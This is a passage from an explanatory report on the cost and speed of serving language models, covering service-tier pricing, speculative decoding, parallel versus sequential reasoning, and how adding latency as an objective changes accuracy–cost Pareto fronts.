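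This changes which configurations look equally expensive. If we count only the arithmetic on the parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens costs about as much as a 4-billion-parameter model writing 24,000. That much extra reasoning can often make up for the small model's weakness. If we count only the cache traffic, the small model can write just 9,000 tokens for the same money.

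Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they counted only operations, every model size was on part of the Pareto front. When they also counted memory traffic, the 14-billion model beat the 4- and 8-billion models even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was on the front only at accuracies near zero. Below about 14 billion parameters, extra resources were better used for a larger model. Above that size, longer reasoning or more attempts became worthwhile. Allocating resources this way reduced the amount needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

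The 14-billion threshold varies between model families, though the reasoning behind it is more general. The threshold was 7 billion in a second family, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The resource figures are estimates calculated from the cost formula and the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip. In the tests with repeated attempts, a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, which overstates every model's accuracy. The formula also assumes large batches, so reading parameters adds almost nothing to the total. On a laptop serving one person, reading parameters can account for most of the total, and a small model may be the better choice.

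Software can also move the threshold. If the model reads only the most relevant parts of its cache, the second term grows much more slowly, and the small models return to the front. In one version of this method, the models reached the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources. How compute translates into cost therefore depends on the provider's software, which a deployer usually cannot see.

A deployer that buys tokens from a provider does not pay for memory traffic directly. The price per token stays flat as an answer gets longer, although the provider's cost per token does not. However, if a request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the whole request. A prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44, although the compute hardly changes.

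### What providers charge for speed

Providers sell the trade-off between speed and cost through service tiers, like those in the earlier price table for GPT-6.2 Astra. For both that model and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch work and twice the standard price for the fast tier, which it called priority processing until July 30, 2026. The request about a bundle of contracts, which costs $1.27 at the standard rate, costs about $0.64 in batch and $2.54 in the fast tier.

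OpenAI's price list gives no speeds for these tiers, so a customer has to measure how much faster the service is. The premium for speed also varies by model. Fast service costs 2.5 times the standard rate on GPT-5.5, twice the standard rate on GPT-6 Astra and 1.75 times on the older GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Claude Fable 5.2 and generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, it runs the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in capabilities. Anthropic does not offer it for batch work.

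The cost of serving the model could plausibly explain charging double the price for 2.5 times the speed. In the Llama 3 70B table, going from 4 chips to 16 multiplies speed by about 2.5 and cost by about 1.6, and that formula understates the cost of speed. But Anthropic does not disclose how it provides the faster service, and the price also reflects what customers will pay.

According to the guide, fast mode generates text faster but doesn't shorten the time to first token. A customer who sends a long document and wants a short answer therefore pays double and saves almost no time. The phrase "up to" also means the gain may be smaller. Fast mode has its own usage limits, and a customer who exceeds them gets an error and must wait or retry at standard speed.

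The price of speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode on February 7, 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that it cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens on Claude Opus 4.6, six times the standard price. Anthropic offered it at half price for the first few days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gave the same prices and reported that Anthropic recommended standard speed for long unattended runs and cost-sensitive work. Anthropic promised a 2.5-times speedup then, as it does now.

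A customer can convert these prices into dollars per second saved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a standard writing speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5. At about 50 tokens per second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, and a 2.5-fold speed-up cuts that to 80. Not counting input tokens, a customer paid an extra $1.25 to save those 120 seconds at Opus 4.6's launch prices, or about a cent per second. On Claude Fable 5.2, where fast mode adds $40 per million output tokens, the extra charge is $0.40, or about a third of a cent per second. The number of output tokens, and so the compute as most studies count it, is the same at both prices and both speeds.

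### A model of the market for time

Sellers of speed also have to decide how many tiers to offer and at what prices. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, treat this as a problem of selling to customers whose impatience the seller cannot observe. They start from a formula for the time that a batch of requests takes:

latency = a × x² + b × x + c + y × (d + e × B + f × B × x)

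Here x is the number of input tokens per request, y the number of output tokens and B the batch size. The first three terms describe the prefill, part of which grows with the square of the prompt length. The bracket is the time per output token, which rises with batch size because the sequences share memory bandwidth. McDougall and Sankaralingam fitted the six constants to timings of Llama 3 70B, with batches of 1 to 64 and prompts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

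Their constants for a group of eight H100s, at $18.32 an hour, imply that a request with 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes about 12.1 seconds when served alone and costs about 6 cents of machine time. In a batch of 64, the same request takes about 15.7 seconds and costs about an eighth of a cent. Batching makes the customer wait about 30% longer and cuts the seller's cost per request by a factor of about 50, even though each request involves the same tokens and the same arithmetic.

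The seller in the model can also offer eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at $30.32 an hour. These take about 0.68 times as long to perform the basic step of writing a token. The paper's table of constants implies a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. At small batch sizes, the B200s therefore deliver an answer in about a third less time, at about 13% higher machine cost.

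Customers differ in how much they will pay, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. Each has a longest acceptable wait, and an answer is worth more the earlier it arrives within that limit. A parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly its value rises with speed, and is high for a live assistant and low for an overnight job. If the gain from the faster chips increases with γ, the seller can set prices at which impatient customers choose the B200s and patient ones the H100s, without asking customers how impatient they are. This condition held in 87 of the 105 settings that McDougall and Sankaralingam tested, and most failures occurred where customers valued the answers too little relative to the cost of the machines.

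They then compared the seller's profit from two tiers with its profit from the better single tier. When the longest acceptable wait was between 30 and 100 seconds, two tiers earned 26% to 66% more, and the advantage grew as the limit increased. When the limit was 10 seconds, two tiers earned 19.9% less than the better single tier, which was the cheaper H100s alone.

The gain also depends on how valuable the answers are. The 26% to 66% gain comes from a setting where machine costs are a substantial share of what customers will pay. When McDougall and Sankaralingam made the answers ten times more valuable, two tiers made less money than one at most time limits, and the largest gain was 1.5%. At that level every customer should get the faster chips, because the extra machine cost is trivial compared with the value of the answer.

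These profits come from a calibrated simulation, and no provider has tested the prices on customers. The constants rest on timings that McDougall and Sankaralingam call measured in the main text but simulated in the appendix. The simulated customers have preferences spread evenly over ranges that the researchers chose. In the model, the seller has no competitors and requests never queue. Sankaralingam works at Nvidia, which makes both chips. The simulation shows why a provider might sell the same model at several speeds, and when that reason disappears, but it does not estimate how much OpenAI or Anthropic earns from its fast tier.

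## Sequential and parallel reasoning under a time limit

A deployer can change response time without paying for a faster service tier by changing how the model reasons. Sequential scaling uses extra compute to extend one chain of reasoning. Parallel scaling uses it to generate several attempts at once and then chooses one answer, often by majority vote. Because the tokens in a chain must be generated one after another, sequential scaling can be slower even when it uses less compute.

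### One long chain or many short ones

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning, using 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. For sequential scaling, they forced the model to reason for 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. For parallel scaling, they fixed the length of each attempt, increased the number of attempts and took the most common answer.

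A single chain of reasoning and a vote over parallel attempts both reached 83.3% accuracy. The single chain needed roughly 2,500 tokens and the vote roughly 21,600, almost nine times as many. The single chain still took 1.6 times as long, because the machine generated 22.7 tokens per second for one chain and about 16 times as many in total when it ran the attempts in parallel.

Extra attempts add little time at small batch sizes because they share each reading of the parameters from memory. Wang and colleagues report that the parameters of a similar 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, while the key-value cache of a 1,024-token attempt takes up a quarter of a gigabyte. Running 16 attempts instead of one raises the amount read at each step from about 64 gigabytes to 68, or 6%, and produces 16 tokens instead of one. For s1.1-32B, going from one attempt to 16 raised accuracy by nearly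 ten points and took almost no extra time. Going to 64 attempts raised accuracy only slightly more, and the caches had begun to slow the machine.

The size of the advantage depends on the model. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, voting reached 80.1% accuracy within 30 seconds, and a single chain took 1.4 times as long to do about as well. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta did not train for long reasoning, hardly improved with a longer chain. For that model, voting was better in both tokens and seconds, so a chart of accuracy against compute would also have favored voting.

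### Speculative decoding

A machine's spare computing capacity can be used to raise accuracy through voting or to reduce latency through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. The large model can check a whole draft in one pass because the drafted tokens already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. In theory, accuracy stays the same, because the large model has accepted or generated every token.

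Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has g tokens. Each run of the large model then yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + a^g tokens.

A four-token draft yields an average of 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens per run of the large model, where the 1 is the token that the large model writes itself and a^k is the chance that the first k drafted tokens are all accepted. Wang and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 0.781 for QwQ-32B with a 7-billion-parameter draft model, which gives about 3.2 tokens per run. If run time is proportional to model size, the four runs of the draft model add 4 × 7 ÷ 32, or about 0.9, of a large-model run. The speed-up is then 3.2 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.7. The best speed-up that Wang and colleagues measured for this pair was 1.64.

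Longer drafts eventually slow the system down, because the later tokens are rarely accepted and each one requires another run of the draft model. The same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.5 for an eight-token draft.

### Results within a minute

Wang and colleagues also combined the two techniques. The table gives their average times and accuracies for s1.1-32B on the MATH problems over three runs.

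| Reasoning length (tokens) | One chain | Several attempts | One chain, drafting | Several attempts, drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 96.2 s, 75.0% | 96.7 s, 79.4% | 55.5 s, 75.0% | 57.2 s, 82.3% |
| 2,048 | 157.9 s, 83.4% | 159.2 s, 86.2% | 91.1 s, 83.4% | 95.9 s, 85.9% |
| 4,096 | 280.6 s, 84.9% | 284.5 s, 88.3% | 161.9 s, 84.9% | 179.1 s, 91.7% |
| 8,192 | 419.5 s, 85.4% | 428.0 s, 89.6% | 241.9 s, 85.4% | 283.1 s, 92.7% |

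At the shortest length, extra attempts raised accuracy by 4.4 points and added half a second. Adding drafting brought accuracy to 82.3% in 57 seconds, less time than the plain chain needed at its shortest setting. The combined method at 2,048 tokens was slightly more accurate than the plain chain at 8,192 tokens and more than four times as fast. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model reached 72.4% accuracy within ten seconds.

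The times in the table's drafting-only column look calculated rather than measured, because each is the plain chain's time divided by about 1.73 and the two methods have identical accuracies. The combined method also scores about three points higher than several attempts alone at three of the four lengths. Speculative decoding should not change accuracy, so that difference must come from a different number of attempts or from chance.

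Drafting and extra attempts both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during memory reads. With too many attempts and too long a draft, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads, and using both techniques can be slower than a plain chain. Wang and colleagues found that drafting mattered more for models that benefit from long reasoning, such as QwQ-32B, while extra attempts mattered more for Llama 3.1 8B.

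A hard deadline also makes it risky to measure answer quality and punctuality separately. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject synthetic laboratory samples, and the system rejected the sample whenever the answer came too late. A simple estimate of the model's value multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. If every answer is valid, this overstates the value delivered by

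p × (1 − p) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

where p is the share that arrive on time. Suppose half the answers arrive on time, and that on-time answers are worth 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The simple estimate is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, but the system gains only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

With a 2.1-second deadline, Haiku's late reasoning answers were worth about 0.25 and its on-time ones about 0.05, and the simple estimate was about twice the delivered value. In a repeat on 300 new decisions, the estimate overstated reasoning's advantage by a similar amount, but the ranking of the model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes changed. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere, but the error occurs whenever a model takes longest on the questions where its answer matters most.

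### When the machine is busy

Extra parallel attempts add little time only when the hardware has spare capacity, and a busy server uses that capacity for other customers' requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their results to hold on phones, personal computers and workstations. They say that on a server handling hundreds or thousands of requests at once, arithmetic is the main bottleneck and the budget can be measured in tokens.

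A deployer that buys tokens pays for every attempt, even if the provider has capacity to spare. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard output price, the vote's 21,600 tokens would cost $0.86 and the single chain's 2,500 would cost $0.10. Wang and colleagues' timings imply that the vote saves roughly 40 to 60 seconds, so each second saved would cost one to two cents. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 saves a second for about a third of a cent. The comparison is rough because s1.1-32B is much smaller than either model, but a company that only wants speed should check the price of faster service first.

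The extra attempts may also cause delay. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer was generated at roughly half the speed, and the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Eight users requesting seven attempts each would also create 56 simultaneous sequences, although each user's attempts could share the work of processing the prompt.

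Gandhi, Hari and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving*, measured how much this delay affects other users. In their tests on Qwen3-32B, half the requests could split an answer into about four independent branches and write them at the same time. Every request had a target of 50 milliseconds per token. At high load, a server that ran every branch at once took 148 milliseconds per step on average, and only 41% of requests met the target. Requests with several branches still progressed quickly because they gained several tokens at each step, while requests without branches waited just as long for a single token.

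Gandhi and colleagues call this delay the branch externality, which is the time a step takes with the extra branches minus the time it would take if every request advanced by one token. At high load, a server that ran all branches produced more tokens in total than a server without branches, but 12% less output that met the target. They then built a controller that adds branches only when the predicted delay fits within the time that the most urgent request can spare. Over a ten-hour trace of requests, 99% met the target, and useful output was 1.77 times that of the server without branches. Voting repeats the whole answer instead of dividing it into branches, but it also adds sequences to the batch, so it probably causes similar delays.

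### Choosing a method for each question

Since neither method is always better, a system can choose one for each question. Huang, Damani and colleagues, in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, give every method a score:

U = a − λ_T × T − λ_L × L

Here a is the expected accuracy, T the number of output tokens and L the latency in seconds. The penalties λ_T and λ_L measure how much the user minds each extra token and second. The system uses the method with the highest weighted sum of accuracy, tokens and latency, which is one of several ways to choose a configuration.

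The candidates were majority voting, best-of-N and beam search, each with several settings. A small neural network predicts accuracy from the question and the method's settings. The system estimates tokens and time from each method's average on the training questions.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With no token penalty, the system tended to choose methods that used many tokens and reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question. As the token penalty rose, it moved questions from beam search to methods that used fewer tokens and generated fewer answers per question. Raising the latency penalty had much the same effect, because beam search, the most accurate method, used the most tokens and time.

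The experiment therefore does not show the two penalties favoring different methods, but Wang and colleagues' figures do. Their vote and their single chain were equally accurate, and the vote used about 19,100 more tokens to save 40 to 60 seconds. Under the rule, the vote is better only if the user would accept more than roughly 300 to 500 extra tokens to save one second.

Using average times worked nearly as well as using the true ones, but each question had a chip to itself. On a shared server, the same method takes longer when traffic is heavy, and Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that averages computed in advance do not respond to this. Their method runs one batch of attempts, times it and scores the answers. It runs a second batch only if the expected improvement is worth more than the expected cost. If the best answer so far ranks above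 a share u of the answers the model would give, N more attempts raise that share on average by

N ÷ (N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) ÷ (N + 1)

With u = 0.9, a second batch of ten attempts has an expected gain of about 0.038. Suppose the user deducts 0.001 from the gain for each attempt and 0.005 for each second of waiting. If the first batch took 3 seconds and the second should take as long, the total deduction is 0.025 and the second batch is worth running. If the first batch took 8 seconds, the deduction is 0.05 and the system should stop. The client doesn't need information about the server's load, because the first batch's time already reflects it.

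Jacobson and colleagues tested the method with simulated latencies, using a combined measure of attempts and time. When a batch's duration did not depend on its size, the method saved almost nothing compared with always making 40 attempts. When duration grew in proportion to size and the user cared strongly about time, it saved 28%, while a version that ignored the first batch's time saved 10%.

### Critical-path latency

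A model can divide one attempt into parts and work on them in parallel, instead of running whole attempts side by side. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this. The model writes an outline of independent subtasks, separate threads work on them without access to one another's work, and a single chain then continues from all their results.

The critical path is the longest sequence of tokens that the model must write one after another, and critical-path latency is its length in tokens. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens, splits into parallel threads of 1,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and finishes with another 500. It writes 8,500 tokens in total, but the critical path is 2,000 + 3,000 + 500 = 5,500. During training, Lian and colleagues rewarded correct answers and added a bonus that grew with the share of tokens off the critical path, which is about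 35% in this example. They capped the bonus so that the model would not give up accuracy for speed.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, the trained model was about as accurate (71.9%) as a version trained to reason in one chain (72.2%). The average critical path fell from 15,100 tokens to 13,200. The average speed-up per problem ranged from 1.03 on the 2025 AIME competition to 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations.

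Critical-path latency matches waiting time only if the time per token doesn't depend on how many threads are running and coordination takes no time. Lian and colleagues checked this on 50 MATH problems, with the threads spread over four chips. The average time fell from 162 to 142 seconds, a speed-up of 1.14. The critical-path speed-up on the full set of 500 problems was 1.23. A deployer that reserved all four chips would pay for about 3.5 times as much machine time to shorten the wait by 12%.

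### Sharing findings and stopping early

Independent attempts often rediscover the same facts. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Collaborative Parallel Thinking, a method in which attempts share findings as they run. After every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts the useful findings from each attempt, and the system removes near-duplicates and adds the rest to every attempt's prompt. Sharing begins only once the attempts are making fewer new discoveries. When it began immediately, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy per attempt on the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament was 53.1%, compared with 58.4% with the usual delay.

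With 64 attempts at each 2025 AIME problem, Qwen3-4B spent about 308 seconds reasoning, and extracting and filtering the findings to exchange took another 54 seconds. The method was still more accurate than independent attempts with a similar total wait. It also generated fewer tokens, but it could need more computation because the machine may have to process each prompt again after an update.

Methods with nearly equal token counts also differed in waiting time. On the tournament problems, sharing findings until the end used 1.52 million tokens per problem and took 482 seconds. Stopping the sharing earlier used 1.51 million tokens and took 413 seconds, but accuracy was about one point lower.

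CoRefine, the method in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), saves tokens by deciding when to stop. The model makes one attempt at a time. After each attempt, a small neural network uses the model's confidence in its tokens to choose whether to accept the answer or have the model check it or try a different approach. CoRefine averages about 2.7 attempts per problem.

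The table compares a majority vote over 20 parallel attempts with CoRefine and a tree version of CoRefine that starts with several attempts at once. All three methods used Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Time (hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 attempts | 14.8 | 7.3 | 86.0% |
| CoRefine, one attempt at a time | 0.7 | 10.1 | 89.3% |
| CoRefine, tree version | 1.4 | 6.1 | 90.7% |

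Making one attempt at a time used 95% fewer tokens than the vote but took 38% longer. The tree version used twice as many tokens as making one attempt at a time and was the fastest of the three. Jin and colleagues argue that using fewer tokens directly reduces time because memory speed limits inference. But because of that same limit, tokens from parallel attempts add almost no time.

The result is less clear across all the tests. With Qwen3-32B, the one-at-a-time version was slower than the vote on two benchmarks and faster on two, and with a smaller DeepSeek model it was faster on all four. Token counts also do not fully explain the timings, since the vote used almost the same number of tokens on the 2024 and 2025 AIME but took 7.3 hours on the first and 21.5 hours on the second. The 38% figure may therefore partly reflect an unusually fast run of the vote. The tree version was faster than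 the vote in all eight comparisons.

### Measured and inferred latency

These comparisons obtain their latency figures in different ways.

| Work | Source of its latency figures |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Timed runs, though the drafting-only times look calculated |
| Huang and colleagues | Timed runs on one A100 chip, then averages for each method |
| Lian and colleagues | Critical-path token counts, with timed runs on 50 problems |
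| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Timed runs on eight H800 chips, including the exchange of findings |
| Jin and colleagues | Timed runs over whole benchmarks |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Simulation |

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, compared checking selected answers a second time with giving the model a longer first attempt. On the MATH problems, selective checking reached 76.3% with about 7,100 tokens per problem, and the longer attempt reached 76.0% with about 5,100. They state that they did not record waiting times or prices. Token counts are a reasonable guide here because the same model does all the work in sequence under both methods. However, the longer attempt's 28% saving in tokens may not mean a 28% saving in time, because the totals include prompt tokens, which add little to the wait.

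## How a third objective changes which configurations are good

A company that compared Wang and colleagues' parallel vote with their single long chain on accuracy and token cost alone would discard the vote, although it was faster. Adding latency as a third objective keeps both options, but it also gives the company more configurations to choose from. The third objective is therefore worth having only if the cheaper configuration is slower often enough to matter.

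### Seven configurations

The seven configurations below are invented and separate from the four in the earlier example. A, G and B could be one model served at three speeds, and C and D a small model served at two. E is an older model, and F is a large model that reasons for a long time.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost | Latency | Accuracy–cost front | Accuracy–latency front | Cost–latency front | Three-objective front |
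|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10¢ | 30 s | yes | | | yes |
| B | 90% | 40¢ | 12 s | | yes | | yes |
| C | 84% | 3¢ | 8 s | yes | | yes | yes |
| D | 84% | 6¢ | 3 s | | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 88% | 12¢ | 32 s | | | | |
| F | 95% | 60¢ | 90 s | yes | yes | | yes |
| G | 90% | 20¢ | 20 s | | | | yes |

On accuracy and cost, A dominates B and G because all three score 90% and A is the cheapest. A also dominates E, and C dominates D, so the front consists of A, C and F. Adding latency as an objective brings B, D and G onto the front, because B and G are faster than A, and D is faster than C. A still dominates E because it is more accurate, cheaper and two seconds faster.

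Suppose a company needs at least 88% accuracy within 15 seconds. Only B qualifies. Someone choosing from the accuracy–cost front would find no suitable configuration, because A and F are too slow and C is too inaccurate.

Suppose the company needs at least 88% accuracy for at most 25 cents and within 25 seconds. Only G qualifies, but G is on none of the three pairwise fronts, so the company would miss it even if it drew all three two-way charts. A dominates G on accuracy and cost but is slower. B dominates it on accuracy and latency but costs more. C and D both dominate it on cost and latency but are less accurate.

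Ties aside, a configuration is on the three-objective front exactly when it is the most accurate choice under some pair of limits on cost and latency. If the limits are set at the cost and latency of a configuration on the front, any other configuration that meets them and is at least as accurate must match or beat it on all three measures, which is possible only if the two are equal on all three. Conversely, if a configuration is off the front, another one dominates it, meeting every limit it meets and being at least as accurate. E is never the sole best choice because A meets any limits that E meets and is at least as accurate.

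### Why the front can only grow

The return of B, D and G illustrates a general rule: ties apart, adding an objective never removes a configuration from the front.

Adding an objective can remove a configuration X from the front only if another configuration ties with X on every original objective. If X drops off, some configuration Y must dominate it on the enlarged set, so Y is at least as good as X on every original objective. Y cannot be better on any of them, because it would then have dominated X before the new objective was added. So Y equals X on all the original objectives and beats it only on the new one.

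Two configurations can tie on both accuracy and cost. In Erdil's calculation for a single chip, a batch of 606 sequences costs the same per token as a batch of 303 and produces the same answers, but each token takes twice as long. Both batch sizes are on the accuracy–cost front, and adding latency as a third objective removes the larger one.

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a configuration is on the front only if no other is at least as good on every objective. Two configurations that tie on every objective therefore exclude each other. With this definition, adding an objective never removes a configuration from the front, even when there are ties, because any Y that keeps X off the larger front would also have kept it off the smaller one. The drawback is that both batch sizes would be missing from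 the accuracy–cost front, which is unhelpful to an engineer who has to pick one.

The rule also means that a third objective cannot correct the opposite mistake of keeping a configuration that is too slow to use. F takes 90 seconds but stays on the front because no other configuration is as accurate, so only a latency limit would exclude it.

### When two objectives are enough

Adding latency as a third objective does not change the accuracy–cost front if, whenever one configuration costs no more than another, it is also no slower.

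The proof shows that the two comparisons always agree about which configuration dominates which.

1. Suppose X dominates Y on accuracy and cost. X costs no more than Y, so by the condition it is no slower. X therefore dominates Y on all three.
2. Suppose X dominates Y on all three. If X is more accurate or cheaper, it also dominates Y on accuracy and cost. The only other possibility is that X ties with Y on both and is faster. But two configurations with the same cost each cost no more than the other, so the condition makes their latencies equal, which is a contradiction.

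Some deployments meet the condition almost automatically. If a company rents one machine and runs one request at a time, each request costs the rental rate multiplied by the time it takes, so cost and latency are proportional. A company that varies only how long a model reasons comes close to meeting it. In the example, removing the faster options B, D and G leaves C, A, E and F, which cost 3, 10, 12 and 60 cents and take 8, 30, 32 and 90 seconds. Their front is A, C and F with or without latency. Fast service tiers break the condition, and parallel attempts can too.

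The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If A took 6 seconds, it would violate the condition because it would cost more than C and also be faster. But A is more accurate than C and C is cheaper than A, so both would be on the front regardless of latency. The only pairs that matter are those in which one configuration dominates the other on accuracy and cost. Before discarding a configuration from an accuracy–cost chart, a company can therefore check whether at least one of the configurations that dominate it is also at least as fast. If so, the company can discard it. In the example, this check discards E and keeps B, D and G.

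A limit that isn't binding has the same effect for a particular user. Suppose a user wants the highest accuracy for at most 25 cents, takes the cheapest option in a tie, and must have an answer within 60 seconds. Without the time limit the user would choose A, which takes 30 seconds. The limit removes F, but A is still the best affordable choice, so latency can be left out of the comparison. The same limit binds for a user with a budget of a dollar, who would otherwise choose F. If the first user's limit drops to 25 seconds, it binds for that user too, and the choice moves to G.

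A latency limit is irrelevant to every user only if all the configurations on the accuracy–cost front meet it, which here means a limit of 90 seconds or more, and if users gain nothing from answers that arrive well within it. Someone who can tolerate 60 seconds but would pay to get an answer in 20 is treating latency as an objective, so G and B belong on that person's list.

### How large the front becomes

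A longer list has a drawback, and probability theory gives a baseline for how much longer it gets. Suppose a company has 100 configurations whose accuracy, cost and latency are random and independent, with no ties.

Start with accuracy and cost, and sort the configurations from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest is always on the front. The second is on it only if it is more accurate than the first, which has a chance of 1/2. The configuration in position u has to be more accurate than all u − 1 cheaper ones, which has a chance of 1/u. The expected size of the front is the sum of these chances:

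1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

With latency added, the configuration in position u is on the front if none of the cheaper ones is both more accurate and faster. In other words, it has to be on the accuracy–latency front of the first u configurations. That front has H(u) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u members on average, so the chance is H(u)/u, and the expected size is

H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + … + H(100)/100 ≈ 14.3

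Jacobovic and Zuk give this step-by-step relation for any number of objectives. A fourth objective raises the average to about 28. With large numbers of configurations, the expected number of non-dominated configurations for d objectives approaches (ln n)^(d−1) ÷ (d − 1)!. Ilienko and Jin (2026) take this formula from earlier work in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. At 100 configurations it gives 4.6 for two objectives and 10.6 for three, still well short of the exact values. Ilienko and Jin prove that the number of dominated points becomes negligible once d grows faster than about 2.9 × ln n. For 100 configurations that threshold is about 13 objectives, where dominance would eliminate only about one configuration on average.

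Accuracy, cost and latency are not independent in real configurations. If accuracy always rose with cost, all 100 configurations would already be on the accuracy–cost front and latency could not add any. If cheaper configurations were also faster, latency would add few. The figures of 5 and 14 are useful reference points for measured fronts.

In the random case, comparing the 100 configurations on two objectives eliminates about 95 of them, while comparing them on three eliminates about 86. Someone then has to choose among the remaining 14 or so using preferences about money and time, because none of them dominates another. Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) explain that adding objectives can produce more solutions that no one can rank against each other, which slows the programs that search for good solutions, and that it also makes the final choice harder for a person.

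That led Brockhoff and Zitzler to ask whether all the objectives are necessary. The idea of dropping some is older. *Consequences of dropping nonessential objectives* (1999) traces a method for doing so in linear problems to 1977. *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009) develops algorithms that cut the number of objectives while preserving as much as possible of the dominance structure (which solutions dominate which).

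The seven configurations form 21 pairs. On accuracy and cost, one configuration dominates the other in five of them: A dominates B, E and G; G dominates B; and C dominates D. When latency is included, only A's dominance over E remains. Dropping latency therefore adds four dominance relations that the full comparison does not support, so latency is not a dispensable objective for this set. It is dispensable among A, C, E and F, because A dominates E with or without latency and no other pair shows dominance in either case.

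This test depends only on the measurements, but a user's preferences can matter too. *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* calls an objective "hidden" if the person choosing cares about it but the search does not optimise it, and "irrelevant" if the search optimises it but the person does not care about it. Latency is a hidden objective when a team tunes a support assistant only on accuracy and cost while customers wait for replies, and an irrelevant one when a team tunes an overnight job for speed.

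### One model or several: customer-service agents

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the business software company Salesforce, shows how much the result can depend on the second measure. It tested 16 systems on 555 simulated business tasks, such as handling a transfer request or a customer's bill. A system succeeds only if it passes every check for the task, and the checks can cover its actions, its reply and the final state of the records.

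Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate and used the fewest tokens, about 24,000 per task, so it dominates the 15 other systems on these two measures. A company that treated tokens as a measure of both cost and latency would choose it, but the comparison comes out differently on the other measures.

| Model | Success rate | Cost of all 555 tasks | Two-objective fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | $16.12 | Tokens, cost, latency |
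| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | $4.77 | Cost |
| Inkling Small | 79.6% | No price per token | Latency |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 64.3% | No price per token | Latency |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | $2.14 | Cost |

GPT-5.6 Luna costs less than a third as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash and completes 16 fewer of the 555 tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the lowest average latency, at 5.86 seconds, followed by Inkling Small at 6.66 seconds. The team ran both open models itself, along with a third, Muse Glimmer 30B. None of the three has a metered price, so the cost comparison covers only the other 13 systems.

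Adding an objective can only grow the front, so we can place most of these models on the three-objective front without any further data. Nemotron and Inkling Small are on the accuracy–latency front, so they stay on the three-objective front whatever they cost to run. GPT-5.6 Luna stays because every more accurate model has a known price and costs more. GPT-4.1 Nano's place is uncertain. Inkling Small is faster and more accurate, so it would dominate GPT-4.1 Nano if a company could run it on all 555 tasks for less than $2.14.

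Some of these places depend on small differences. The main ranking uses one run per model, and across three runs Gemini 3.8 Flash's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Gemini came first in all three, so its position looks fairly safe, but models close to each other in the ranking swapped places. The prices are list prices with no discount for cached tokens, and Gemini's is an introductory price that lasts until the end of 2026. A price rise would not remove the most accurate model from the front, and Gemini's bill would have to more than triple before GPT-5.6 Terra joined the cost front. The latency figures are less likely to hold elsewhere, since they also reflect how busy each provider was and the software that connected the models to the test.

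### A correlation of 0.987: agents for software developers

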